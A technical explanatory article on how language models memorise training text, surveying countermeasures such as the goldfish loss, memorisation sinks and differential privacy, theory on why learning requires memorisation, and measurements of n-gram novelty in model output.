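A model trained with the goldfish loss learns from fewer of the tokens it processes, so it needs more text to reach the same validation loss. With one token in four omitted from the loss, Hans and colleagues had to process 26.7 billion tokens to train on the same number of predictions as an ordinary run of 20 billion. With the extra text, the validation losses were nearly identical. Benchmark scores did not differ systematically even without it. Omitting one token in 50 requires only about 2% more text.

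In the Gutenberg tests, perplexity on Wikipedia text was slightly worse with the goldfish loss at 1 billion parameters (18.96, against 18.71 without it) and better at 8 billion (12.44, against 13.15). Xu and colleagues used the same random seed throughout, so it is unclear whether the improvement would recur with other seeds.

Goldfish models still retain a good deal about their training texts. Hans and colleagues calibrated a loss-based test to wrongly flag one unseen article in a thousand. It detected 97.6% of the repeated articles in the ordinary model and 8.5% in the model with one token in four omitted. A more sensitive version, which also accounted for how compressible each article was, detected 88.5% even in the goldfish model. In the 100-epoch test, outputs that matched no article exactly were often close in meaning to one. For semantic similarity, the goldfish model scored 75%, the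 ordinary model 97% and an untrained control 5%.

An attacker can also search for the missing tokens. Hans and colleagues followed the 30 most probable partial continuations at each step instead of only the best one. With one token in three omitted from the loss, the model still resisted extraction. The fewer tokens the loss omitted, the more the search gained over greedy decoding. With one token in 50 omitted, 36% of all 50-token passages contain no omitted token, so the standard extraction test would often encounter none. The Gutenberg and Apertus studies mostly tested 500-token continuations, almost all of which contain several omitted tokens, and neither study reports an attack by search.

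### Near-copies fill the gaps

The strongest evidence against the goldfish loss comes from the passages that Apertus still reproduced after training with it. Of 10,672 Gutenberg excerpts, 22 reached a similarity of 0.7 or more, not counting the tables, recipe lists and other formulaic text that Hernández-Cano and colleagues excluded. All 22 came from canonical works, including the Bible, the US Constitution, Shakespeare's plays and Keats's poems, which also appear many times elsewhere on the web.

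The planted excerpts had a line break about every 21 tokens, while web versions broke their lines in other places. A 50-token window therefore contained two or three line breaks, and almost every window in the web version gave a different hash. The loss then omitted different tokens in the two versions, so most tokens omitted from one were included in the other. If the omissions are independent, only one token in 2,500 is omitted from both. Even if the loss omits one token in four, only one in 16 is omitted from both of two versions, and one in 64 from all of three.

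Hans and colleagues recommended standardising the text before hashing it, for example by removing unusual spaces and dashes. This would help with line breaks but not with a different translation, a modernised spelling or a quotation that starts in mid-sentence. The hashes match again after the first h tokens of a quotation, so long quotations are affected less. The method therefore works least well on famous texts, which models memorise most.

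A model may be able to reproduce a passage without training on even a near-copy of the whole. Liu and colleagues found that a retrained model could still complete many deleted passages, and they also produced this effect deliberately. They chose six texts that a model had not seen and fine-tuned models on data that shared no run of n tokens with them, until the models could complete the texts. One way was to include many shorter fragments of the target, which the model combined into the whole. An attacker who knows a text can therefore teach it to a model without including the whole text in the training data. This ability to combine fragments also weakens any method that hides a few tokens per copy, because the fragments in a large corpus rarely all have the same gaps.

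### Moving a passage deeper into the context

The Gutenberg study also found that models recalled an excerpt best when the prompt was the very beginning of the training sequence, and that recall dropped sharply when the prompt started even 100 tokens later. In the models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, a 50-token prompt from the beginning triggered more copying than a much longer one, although longer prompts usually trigger more. Xu and colleagues call this positional fragility. They suggest that models rely on the first tokens in the context window, the text a model can read at once, to retrieve the rest.

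They turned this into a countermeasure by replacing the first 4,000 tokens of each repeated excerpt with different unrelated text in each copy, so the repeated part always started deep inside the window. After 128 appearances, the 8-billion-parameter model's similarity score was 0.18, down from 0.97, and benchmark performance did not decline.

The model had still learned the passages. Its perplexity on the true continuation was 82 for excerpts that had appeared once and 3.6 for those that had appeared 128 times. For the latter, this is equivalent to choosing among fewer than four equally likely tokens at each step. The prompts contained only text from the repeated part, and they might have recovered more if they had begun with 4,000 tokens of other material, as in training.

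The effect may be weaker in ordinary corpora. Each Gutenberg excerpt filled the context window exactly, so the model always saw a given sentence at the same position. In ordinary corpora, copies of a popular book appear at many different positions in the window. Cooper and colleagues could extract *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B with prompts taken from almost anywhere in the text.

### Neurons set aside for memorising

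The goldfish loss is meant to stop the model from memorising a passage. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) instead let the model memorise it, but in neurons they could delete afterwards. The idea comes from example-tied dropout, one of the regularisers that Sakarvadia and colleagues tested.

Suppose a feedforward layer has 1,000 neurons, and the developer designates 700 as shared and 300 as sinks. Each passage in the corpus has an identifier, which the program uses to calculate which 90 sinks to switch on. Whenever the model trains on that passage, the 700 shared neurons and the same 90 sinks are active, while the other 210 sinks are off and do not change. After training, the developer deletes all 300 sinks. Ghosal and colleagues used these proportions in their main experiment. There are far too few sinks to give each passage its own, so passages share them in different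 combinations.

The method relies on forgetting. Grammar and common facts accumulate in the shared neurons because almost every passage reinforces them. Details of a single passage also enter the shared neurons, but training on other text keeps overwriting them. A sink neuron is off for 70% of other passages, so it retains the details longer. Once a passage's sink neurons hold most of its details, the model predicts the passage well, and each repeat changes the shared neurons less. Ghosal and colleagues followed one story that was repeated every 40 steps and found that its loss rose and fell much less than in ordinary training.

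Two simpler approaches had failed. The first was to train a model normally, then find and delete the neurons responsible for a memorised passage. This worked fairly well for strings of random tokens but did more damage to the rest of the model when the passages were natural stories, because the model had stored them using the same mechanisms it used for language in general. The second was to let repeated passages update only one set of neurons and all other text only another set. The model learned more slowly, and deleting the first set still harmed it because the second had come to depend on the first during training. Switching sinks on only occasionally prevents this dependence, much as ordinary dropout stops units from relying on particular other units.

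The main test used 100 short children's stories, each repeated 128 times among 20,000 others.

| Training | Loss on the repeated stories | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with repeats | almost zero | reference |
| With sinks, after deleting them | about 66% of that of a model that had not memorised the stories | about the same as the reference |
| Ordinary, without the repeated stories | that of a model that had not memorised them | worse than the reference |

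Deleting the sinks therefore removed about two thirds of the memorisation, as measured by the loss, and kept the benefit of training on the stories. In larger tests, Ghosal and colleagues trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 1 and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text. With ordinary training, the loss on repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new ones. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of this gap, and validation loss stayed close to that of ordinary training.

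Closing half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones would make verbatim copying much less likely. If the loss on new stories were 2 nats per token, the ordinary model's loss on repeated ones would be 0.01, and it would reproduce a typical 50-token passage about 61% of the time. At a loss of 1 nat, the probability would be about 10⁻²². But the loss is an average, so a few passages could remain fully memorised even if others did not. Ghosal and colleagues measured only the loss and left extraction attacks to future work.

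In practice, it is difficult to give every copy of a passage the same identifier, as the method requires. The method still worked when 10% of repeats had wrong identifiers, but much less well at 50%. A developer therefore has to find the duplicates first, which is most of the work of removing them. Sinks make sense mainly when the repeats are valuable, for instance when a developer trains many times on a small body of good text. They also raised validation loss more in smaller models. This may partly explain why example-tied dropout ruined the small transformers of Sakarvadia and colleagues, although the two studies also divided their networks differently.

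### Differential privacy

Neither of these methods comes with a guarantee. Differential privacy does, because it limits how different the trained model can be with and without any one example. The training program computes a separate gradient for each example, which is the list of weight changes that would reduce the loss on that example fastest. If the gradient's length exceeds a fixed cap C, the program shrinks it to C, which is called clipping. It then adds the gradients together, adds random noise and divides by the number of examples B:

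update direction = (1/B) × [Σᵢ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise],

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i, ‖gᵢ‖ is its length, and the noise in each direction has a standard deviation of σC. A gradient of (3, 4), for example, has length 5. With a cap of 1, clipping turns it into (0.6, 0.8).

Suppose a batch has 10,000 examples, each example's gradient is capped at 1, and the noise added to their sum has a standard deviation of 10. A pattern shared by all the examples can move the sum by up to 10,000, so the noise hardly affects it, but a detail found in only one example can move the sum by at most 1, which the noise hides. Many developers also clip gradients to keep training stable, and this happened at almost every step of Apertus's training. That kind of clipping caps the combined gradient of the whole batch and adds no noise, so it provides no privacy guarantee.

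The guarantee has two parameters, ε and δ. For any possible outcome of training, such as "the model outputs this phone number",

probability with the example ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ.

A small ε means the example makes little difference, and δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the bound fails. Because the inequality covers every outcome, it applies to exact copies, near-copies, paraphrases and tests of whether the example was in the training data.

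In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini and colleagues trained their small LSTM with differential privacy. Without it, the canary had an estimated exposure of 31 bits and they could extract it. Private training reduced the exposure to between about 1 and 3 bits, close to that of a canary the model never learned. Exposure stayed this low even with so little noise that ε was a billion, which makes the formal guarantee meaningless. Test loss rose from 1.17 to 1.26 with the least noise and to 1.69 with the most.

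*VaultGemma* (2025) used the method to train a language model with 1 billion parameters from start to finish, on the same mixture of data as Google's Gemma 2 models. The model was the largest openly released one trained this way at the time. It is still less useful than models trained without privacy protection, but according to the paper, better methods can narrow the gap.

The value of ε determines how well the guarantee protects a secret. Suppose a random nine-digit number occurs in one training sequence. A model that never saw the number would produce it in a single guess with probability 10⁻⁹. If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, training on the sequence can multiply that probability by at most e^ε, or about 7.4, which raises it to about 7.4 × 10⁻⁹.

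The guarantee weakens quickly for a secret that appears in several sequences, because ε grows in proportion to their number. With ten sequences, ε is 20 and e^ε is about 485 million, which raises the limit on the risk to roughly one in two. The true risk may be much lower, as Carlini and colleagues' result with an ε of a billion suggests, but the guarantee no longer excludes a high one. It therefore covers a private letter that occurs once, but offers almost no assurance for a famous novel with thousands of copies. The goldfish loss, by contrast, can prevent a model from memorising a long text even when the corpus contains a hundred identical copies, but a short secret may fall entirely between the tokens that the loss leaves out.

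### Fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune on small private datasets for several epochs, so memorisation can be a greater risk there than in pretraining. Besides their early-stopping rule, Slack and Al Moubayed tested a penalty on short runs of words. They ran the original model alongside the one in training and compared the probabilities that the two gave to each run of tokens g. The penalty is

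λ × Σ [max(0, p_new(g) − p_original(g) − τ)]²,

where τ is a margin within which the probability may rise freely and λ sets the strength. If the original model gives a four-token run a probability of 0.1, the new model gives it 0.9 and τ is 0.2, the run adds 0.6² = 0.36 to the sum. A run that the original model already predicted well adds nothing, so the penalty leaves common phrases alone.

The table shows averages over six models with 2.8 to 70 billion parameters. The last column shows how far task performance fell below each model's best without countermeasures.

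| Method | Training examples extracted | Loss of task performance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.4% | – |
| Early stopping | 8.3% | 7.8% |
| Goldfish loss | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| Penalty on short runs | 5.5% | 5.0% |

Models trained with the penalty yielded about a third less training text than models stopped early, and they lost less performance. The penalty did only slightly better than the goldfish loss overall, and it did worse on Mistral 7B. The comparison may also be unfair to the goldfish loss, because Slack and Al Moubayed describe their version as sampling the omitted tokens at random. If the program drew a new sample in each of the eight epochs, the model would have trained on nearly every token at least once. The penalty also requires running a second model throughout training, which adds computation.

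Fine-tuning usually omits the user's input from the loss, so the model trains to predict only the answer and uses the input as context. The email experiments in *Unmasking the Secret Code* showed that a model memorises a code mainly when this context does not show it. The paper reports the same result for a 20-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to classify bank customers' questions and to give a four-digit reference code in each answer. When the input also showed the code, median exposure was still below 1.2 bits after 64 appearances. When it did not, exposure reached its maximum of 13.3 bits by 16 appearances. A model that read longer codes from screenshots behaved in the same way. When the screenshot showed the code in binary form, memorisation was between the two extremes at up to 16 appearances, though the input still contained all the information.

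A model is much more likely to memorise a private detail, such as an account number, if developers redact it from the inputs but leave it in the answers than if they leave it in both.

When a code appeared in fine-tuning also mattered, and the effect depended on the learning rate. With a constant rate, codes that appeared eight times in the first fifth of fine-tuning had a median exposure of 3.7 bits, compared with 13.3 bits for those in the last fifth. When the rate fell towards zero, the median was 8.8 bits for early codes and 1.3 bits for late ones. Wei and colleagues' advice to place sensitive text early in training may therefore be wrong for a fine-tuning run whose last updates are very small.

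## What is lost when memorising is suppressed?

The goldfish loss left average benchmark scores about the same, while private training made predictions clearly worse. Average scores can hide larger drops on particular kinds of examples. A model that stores less about individual examples should do worst on things that appeared only once or twice in training, which are common in natural text. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this into a mathematical argument that the most accurate learner sometimes has to memorise.

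### Examples that occur once

Feldman considers classification, in which a learner sees labelled examples and then has to label new ones. The examples come from many subpopulations, such as different species of bird photographed from different angles, and each subpopulation has one correct label. Feldman defines how far a learner has memorised the label of example i as

P(correct on i after training with i) − P(correct on i after training without i).

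If a model labels a photograph correctly 95% of the time after training on it and 20% of the time after training without it, the score is 0.75.

Suppose there are 1,000 equally common subpopulations and the learner gets 1,000 examples. A given subpopulation appears exactly once with probability 1,000 × (1/1,000) × (999/1,000)⁹⁹⁹, or about 37%. (The result is close to 1/e for any large number in place of 1,000.) Another 37% of subpopulations never appear, and 26% appear at least twice. Every learner has to guess on new examples from subpopulations that never appeared. A learner that does not fit labels it has seen only once also has to guess on those that appeared once. If there are so many possible labels that guesses are nearly always wrong, its error rate is about 74% instead of 37%.

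In real data, subpopulations differ in frequency, so some of those seen once will come up again and others probably never will. A single example does not show which kind it belongs to, so a learner can only be sure of keeping the useful labels by memorising the useless ones too. Likewise, if a label that appears once is more likely to be right than any other, the best choice is to fit it, even though some such labels are wrong.

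Feldman proves that a learner's expected error is at least

lowest achievable error + τ × (number of examples seen once that it fails to fit),

where τ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared once. Feldman's numerical example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and τ is about 0.47/50,000. Multiplying the two gives an extra error of 8 percentage points if every guess is wrong. With ten equally common labels, one guess in ten is right, so the extra error is about 7 points, on top of an unavoidable 15%.

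The argument assumes that examples from other subpopulations reveal little about the label of an unseen one, that the learning algorithm is not given the true frequencies, and that fitting one example improves predictions for the rest of its subpopulation. It also assumes that enough subpopulations have a frequency near one in n, where n is the number of examples. If every subpopulation were either common or extremely rare, ignoring the examples seen once would barely increase the error on new data.

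### Tests on images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image classifiers. They trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared those trained on a given image with those trained without it. Retraining a network without each example in turn would have taken far too long.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for the same number of images chosen at random. The memorised images were therefore somewhat more useful than average, although some were outliers or mislabelled.

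The theory also predicts that a memorised example helps mainly with the few test cases that resemble it. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which one memorised training image raised accuracy on one test image by at least 15 percentage points. These pairs involved 888 test images, or 8.9% of the test set. When they retrained without the influential training images, overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%, and almost all of that loss came from the 888 test images, on which accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%.

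Some of this benefit is an artefact of how people collected the images. Where the influence exceeded 40 points, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. Fewer than a fifth of the pairs were of this kind, and most of the others showed similar but separate scenes. The experiments also removed whole images, so the networks lost any general information in them as well as the memorised labels. The experiments show that rare examples are valuable, but a network might get part of that value without memorising them.

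### Storing details that turn out to be useless

A class label carries only a few bits, so memorising one requires storing far less information than memorising a paragraph. In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) constructed tasks in which an accurate learner has to store nearly the whole example.

One of them is a simplified version of language modelling. Each subpopulation has its own string of random bits. A training example consists of the subpopulation's number, the beginning of its string up to a random point, and the next bit. At test time, the learner gets another beginning of random length and has to predict the next bit. A learner that has seen the first 600 bits of string 17 may have to predict bit 5 or bit 480. It can't infer these bits from the other strings, so it has to store all 600.

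For a single string of d bits, Brown and colleagues prove that a learner whose error is within ε of the best possible must retain at least

(d + 1)/2 × [1 − h(2ε)] bits,

where (d + 1)/2 is the average length of the training example and h(q) is the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability q. For a 1,000-bit string and an ε of 0.01, that comes to about 430 bits out of an average of 500.

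In the full task, random errors flip some of the bits. With only one copy of a string, the learner cannot tell which bits are wrong, so it has to store the errors too, although they are useless for prediction. In a second task, each class fixes a few features and leaves the others random. A single example does not show which features matter, so the learner again has to store useless ones. Brown and colleagues trained simple neural networks and logistic regression models on data of this kind, then attacked them. When an example was the only one of its class, they recovered more than 97% of its bits on average.

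Having more examples of the same kind reduces what a learner has to store. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) calculated the reduction in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*. In the task with fixed and random features, a learner with one example has to store on the order of d bits of useless detail, where d is the number of features. With n examples, the requirement falls to about d/4ⁿ, because comparing examples soon shows which features vary. For 10,000 features, three examples reduce it from roughly 10,000 bits to roughly 160, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. In two other tasks, it falls only as d/n. The examples have to be different, because extra copies of the same page would not help a learner separate what matters from what does not.

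### Facts and passages

Brown and colleagues assume that subpopulations are independent, which they call a significant simplification for natural language. According to a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is also unclear whether such theoretical settings carry over to typical datasets. English is much more predictable than random bits, and a model can learn a good deal about a rare topic from related ones.

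Language, unlike strings of random bits, also lets us distinguish a fact from the passage that states it. The same fact can be worded in many ways, so a model that has learned where Marie Curie was born can use that information in sentences it has never seen. A passage is defined by its exact wording, so a paraphrase counts as a different passage.

In Feldman's formula, the error added by failing to store something depends on how likely it is to be needed again. Many future texts may mention where a minor politician was born, but very few will contain the fifty words that came next in the article that reported it. The theory therefore gives a much stronger reason to memorise the facts in most prose than the wording. The exceptions are texts that people quote exactly, such as laws, scripture, poems and software licences, and a model that cannot reproduce these is less useful.

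The experiments with reworded biographies showed that models can learn facts without a fixed wording. Facts that the corpus states in only one way are harder, because the model has to learn them from that one sentence.

The goldfish loss could prevent a model from learning some facts. If the answer to a question is a single token that occurs in one sentence, and the loss omits one token in four, there is a 25% chance that the model never learns to predict the answer there, however many copies of the sentence the corpus contains. If three differently worded sentences state the fact, the chance that the loss omits the answer in all of them is about 1.6%. The same risk applies to a rare word that occurs mainly in one set phrase. If the loss omits one token in 50, as in Apertus, the risk for a single sentence is only 2%.

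Average benchmark scores could easily miss this kind of loss. A proper test would group facts and words by how often they occur in the corpus, then compare recall for each group with and without the goldfish loss. No such comparison appears to have been published for either the goldfish loss or memorisation sinks.

### Penalising memorisation directly

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) ran a more general experiment in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave every training example a second, random label and attached an extra output layer that tried to predict it from the network's internal activations. Because the random labels follow no pattern, this layer can succeed only if the activations identify individual examples. In an image classifier trained normally on ImageNet, the layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly,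 even though there were 100,000 possible labels.

Becker and colleagues then turned the measurement into a regulariser by penalising the rest of the network whenever the extra layer succeeded. A strong enough penalty reduced the extra layer's accuracy to chance. The effect on the network's real task depended on the data.

| Training data | Test accuracy with memorisation suppressed |
|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | rose by 1.5 points to 68.5% |
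| ImageNet with some labels made wrong | rose substantially |
| Small fractions of ImageNet | did not improve |
| ImageNet classes cut to fewer than 80 images | network no longer learned these classes |
| CIFAR-100 | fell |
| Yahoo! Answers (text) | did not improve |

They argue that the penalty forces a network to rely on features that many examples of a class share. Those features reflect the class itself when it has plenty of examples, but when it has few, they may be coincidences in the sample, and resemblance to a single remembered example is a better guide. Feldman's theory predicts the result for rare classes. Near-duplicates between the training and test images account for part of the drop on CIFAR-100.

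For the text experiment, Becker and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a transformer, to classify questions and answers by topic. The penalty reduced memorisation in every layer, but test accuracy did not improve. They think this suggests that memorisation may help on this task, though the result would look the same if memorisation made no difference. The experiment also covers only one model and one dataset, and classifying by topic requires little recall of rare facts or exact wording.

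Their measure also differs from Feldman's, and the two scores had a correlation of only 0.08 across CIFAR-100 training images. Feldman's score is high only when the other examples do not help the network predict an image's label, whereas the extra layer can detect any image that leaves a distinctive trace, including one the network would have classified correctly without training on it.

### When memorising gets in the way

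Suppressing memorisation can also help a network to learn. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) argues this, and the argument is strongest for exceptions to a misleading pattern. Suppose that 95% of the cows in a photo collection stand on grass and 5% stand on beaches. A network can learn that grass means "cow" and then memorise the beach photographs one by one, which brings its training loss close to zero. Weight updates shrink as the error shrinks, so the network has almost no pressure to learn the shape of a cow, and it fails on the next cow on a beach. If it had been unable to memorise the exceptions, their loss would have stayed high until it learned the shape.

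Feldman's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the rare cases have little in common with the rest. The beach photographs share a pattern with the others, but once a model has memorised them, training no longer pushes it to learn that pattern. Memorising can also use up capacity that a model needs for useful facts, as memorising junk text did in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments.

According to Becker and colleagues' summary of *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, whether memorising does harm depends on the quality of the data and on how quickly the network picks up features specific to single examples. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) cites studies that link memorisation to worse performance in logic, mathematics and programming, but also one in which memorising wrong labels did not harm factual reasoning. Its own method first trains a model to learn data by rote, then fine-tunes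 it on what the data mean, so that it can generalise from what it has memorised. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can also combine memorised rare examples to handle new cases.

Whether there is a rule to learn explains much of the disagreement. A model can learn a rule for modular division, but it has to memorise a person's birthplace. A general corpus contains both kinds of material, so a method that suppresses memorisation equally everywhere is likely to help the model learn rules but harm its recall of facts.

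### Keeping facts in a separate memory

One proposed solution is to store knowledge outside the main model, so that developers can enlarge, replace or remove it separately. Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, trained a second language model to act as the memory. Both models read the same text, and the system averages their predictions:

P(next token) = (1 − α) × P_main + α × P_memory.

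If the main model gives the right answer a probability of 0.2, the memory gives it 0.8 and α is 0.5, the combined probability is 0.5.

The memory learns partly by imitating a search engine. For each position in the corpus, a program finds the most similar contexts elsewhere in the corpus and records which tokens followed them, giving closer matches more weight. The memory is trained to reproduce this distribution and to predict the actual next token. After training, the system no longer needs the search.

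Adding a 6.9-billion-parameter memory to a 410-million-parameter main model raised the average score on 17 benchmarks from 29.86 to 37.34, slightly above the 37.24 of an ordinary 12-billion-parameter model. This does not show that the system has separated facts from reasoning, because the memory started as a complete language model, which scored 36.30 by itself, and then trained on another 300 billion tokens. When Wei and colleagues paired the memory with a main model of the same size, two of the factual question sets had the best results with α set to 1, which gives the main model no weight.

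A comparison on biology tasks better isolates the effect of the training method. The main model had 1.7 billion parameters and scored 5.39 on its own. Attaching a second model of the same size raised the score to 13.00 when the second model had ordinary further training, and to 23.21 when it had trained as a memory.

The memory also made training text easier to extract. Wei and colleagues compared it with a model given ordinary further training on the same text with the same budget. They took 1,024 training examples about enzymes and gave each model the task description and the first eight tokens of the answer. The further-trained model reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly in 42.4% of cases, and the memory did so in 49.7%. When they hid a four-word phrase from another set of examples, the further-trained model reproduced it in 22.6% of cases and the memory in 56.5%.

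These rates overstate how much unique text the models had stored, because the answers were formulaic and the test had no baseline of unseen examples. Only 30 of the 1,024 continuations occurred just once in the training data. The memory reproduced 11 of those and the ordinary model 6. These counts are too small to establish how large the difference is for unique text, but it makes sense that the memory reproduced more, since its training target comes from whatever followed similar passages in the corpus. Wei and colleagues present the result as an advantage, because it makes the memory's output easier to trace to its training data.

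To prevent copying, how a memory stores its content matters more than whether it is separate from the model. Wei and colleagues describe an earlier design, Limited Memory Language Models, that keeps facts in an external database. Its developers mark the factual values in the training text and leave them out of the loss, so the model learns to look them up instead of storing them. A database entry that gives a person's birthplace need not preserve the wording of the sentence that reported it, and a developer can correct or delete the entry without retraining the model. Systems that retrieve whole passages also allow deletion, but they keep the original text word for word.

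## How new is the text that models write, and does novelty cost quality?

To measure how much of a model's ordinary output is new, researchers generate text with the model and search the whole training corpus for each short run of words in that text. Extraction tests don't measure this.

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or tokens. The n-gram novelty of a text is the share of its n-grams that do not occur in the corpus. Suppose the corpus is two sentences, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the dog slept on the sofa", and a model writes "the cat slept on the mat".

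| Length of run | Runs in the sentence | New runs | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6 | none | 0% |
| 2 words | 5 | "cat slept" | 20% |
| 3 words | 4 | "the cat slept", "cat slept on" | 50% |
| 4 words | 3 | all three | 100% |

In a large corpus, the proportion of word sequences that are new can only rise with sequence length, because any sequence that contains a new pair of words is itself new. A novelty figure therefore means little unless the sequence length is given. It also needs a human baseline, since people reuse phrases too, and most word pairs in tomorrow's newspaper have appeared in print before. The usual baseline is human text of the same kind that the model has not trained on. If the model's text has a lower proportion of new sequences than the baseline, the model depends on its corpus more than a person writing in that genre would. If the proportion is higher, the model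 may be original or incoherent, since close to 100% of the sequences in randomly chosen words would be new.

### From RAVEN to Pythia

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021), in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, introduced a set of novelty tests called RAVEN. They trained an LSTM and two kinds of transformer on WikiText-103, gave each model 1,000 excerpts from articles kept out of training, and had it continue each excerpt for 1,000 words. The human baseline was the text that followed each excerpt in the original article.

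Only 2% to 3% of the word pairs in the models' text were absent from the training data, compared with 6% in the human text. For runs of three words, 17% to 22% were new in the models' text and 31% in the human text. For runs longer than six words, the models' text was more novel than the human text. The models mostly reused word pairs from the training data but combined them into new sentences. For one transformer, 74% of sentences had a grammatical structure found in no training sentence, so the model was doing more than swapping words in a memorised template. McCoy and colleagues also compared GPT-2's text with its own, larger training corpus and found that it coined words such as "IKEA-ness".

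Very long copies were rare, but GPT-2 sometimes reproduced training passages of more than 1,000 words. All three WikiText models generated the same 100-word passage, which occurred 56 times in the training set. That set includes 159 formulaic articles about the Boat Race, a rowing competition. This fits later evidence that models copy duplicated text far more than unique text.

Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG*, repeated the comparison on the Pythia models, whose training corpus, the Pile, has 334 billion tokens. Their search tool, Rusty-DAWG, turns the corpus into a network of states joined by arrows. By following the arrows as it reads a text, the program finds, for each token, the longest run ending there that also occurs in the corpus. The time this takes does not depend on the size of the corpus, but the network needs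 about 29 bytes of memory per corpus token, compared with 7 for a suffix array.

Their first baseline, the Pile's validation text, was contaminated. A quarter of its 1,000-token documents shared a run of at least 50 tokens with the training text, and 2.4% appeared there in full. Almost any model would look novel compared with this baseline, so they added Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's collection ended.

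| Share of runs that are new | Pythia 12B | Later human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

Pythia produced more new token pairs than people did but fewer new long sequences, the opposite of the RAVEN result. The crossover came at about four tokens. Merrill and colleagues suggest that the larger models and corpus may explain the difference. The sampling method probably matters as well. McCoy and colleagues let their models choose only among the 40 most probable words at each step, which rules out many unusual pairs, while Merrill and colleagues sampled from the whole vocabulary.

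Subject matter may also explain part of Pythia's excess of long copies. Many of the copied runs were software licences and standard opening lines of code, including a 64-token piece of a licence that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile. Reddit posts and scientific papers seldom contain such text, so the baseline may understate how much people repeat when they write code.

Larger models produced less new text at every run length. Merrill and colleagues also measured the average length of the longest familiar run ending at each token. It was 4.18 tokens for the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters), 6.19 for the largest (12 billion) and 4.74 for the human text. Novelty at or above the human level is not evidence that a model writes as well as people do, because small models also make more mistakes, and a nonsensical phrase counts as new. The earlier RAVEN study found no clear effect of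 model size, but the largest model it tested was GPT-2.

### Temperature

The easiest way to make a model's output more novel is to raise the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the program picks less probable tokens. If the model gives token i the probability pᵢ, a program sampling at temperature T uses

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

instead. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most probable tokens, and at 0 the program always picks the top one, which is greedy decoding.

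Suppose that after "The dog" the model gives "barked" a probability of 0.7, "growled" 0.2 and "sang" 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, these become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02. At a temperature of 2, they become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20. The higher temperature makes "growled", a reasonable alternative, more likely, but it also doubles the probability of "sang". The formula uses only each word's probability, so it does not distinguish words that are improbable because they are fresh from those that are improbable because they are wrong.

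Small increases in the chance of a bad word add up over a passage. If 1% of the probability at each step falls on words that do not fit, a 50-word passage has a 61% chance of containing none of them. If a higher temperature raises that share to 3%, the chance falls to 22%.

Merrill and colleagues found that lowering Pythia 12B's temperature from 1 to 0.5 cut the share of 10-token runs not found in its training data from 93% to 71%. Raising it to 1.1 shortened the average run found there to 4.34 tokens, below the average for the human text. Beam search, which looks for the most probable whole sequence, led to the most extreme copying. With eight candidate sequences at each step, it produced a document containing a 408-token run from the training data.

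McCoy and colleagues found that every change of settings that increased novelty also lowered quality. However, they measured quality by the probability that another language model assigned to the text. An unusual but excellent sentence also has a low probability, so this measure partly builds in the trade-off. With one common setting, GPT-2 came close to human web text in both novelty and quality, as measured here. Its perplexity was 93.7, compared with 89.4 for the human text. Its duplication score, which is the average length of the shortest new run of words ending at each word (counting anything above five as five), was 4.41, compared with 4.47 for the human text.

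### Scoring novelty and quality together

A better test of the trade-off uses a separate judgement of quality. Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, had GPT-4o rate each output for the task at hand, rescaled the rating to between 0 and 1, and combined it with the share of new n-grams in a harmonic mean:

novelty = 2 × originality × quality / (originality + quality).

The harmonic mean is low if either quality or originality is low. An output with a quality of 0.9 and an originality of 0.1 scores 0.18, although its ordinary average would be 0.5. Pure nonsense scores zero, however original it is. GPT-4o's ratings correlated only moderately with people's ratings (0.53 to 0.62).

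The models finished short stories, wrote single lines of poetry on request, and solved practical problems by using household objects in unusual ways. The table shows results for the last two tasks, with originality measured on five-token runs. OLMo 7B is an open model whose training data the researchers could search. OLMo 7B Instruct is the same model after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. The joint score is averaged over individual outputs, so it differs from the harmonic mean of the two columns beside it.

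| Task | Writer | Quality | New five-token runs | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry | Reference answers | 0.63 | 36% | 0.36 |
| | OLMo 7B | 0.39 | 41% | 0.26 |
| | OLMo 7B Instruct | 0.62 | 71% | 0.59 |
| Practical problems | Reference answers | 0.91 | 60% | 0.73 |
| | OLMo 7B | 0.46 | 52% | 0.43 |
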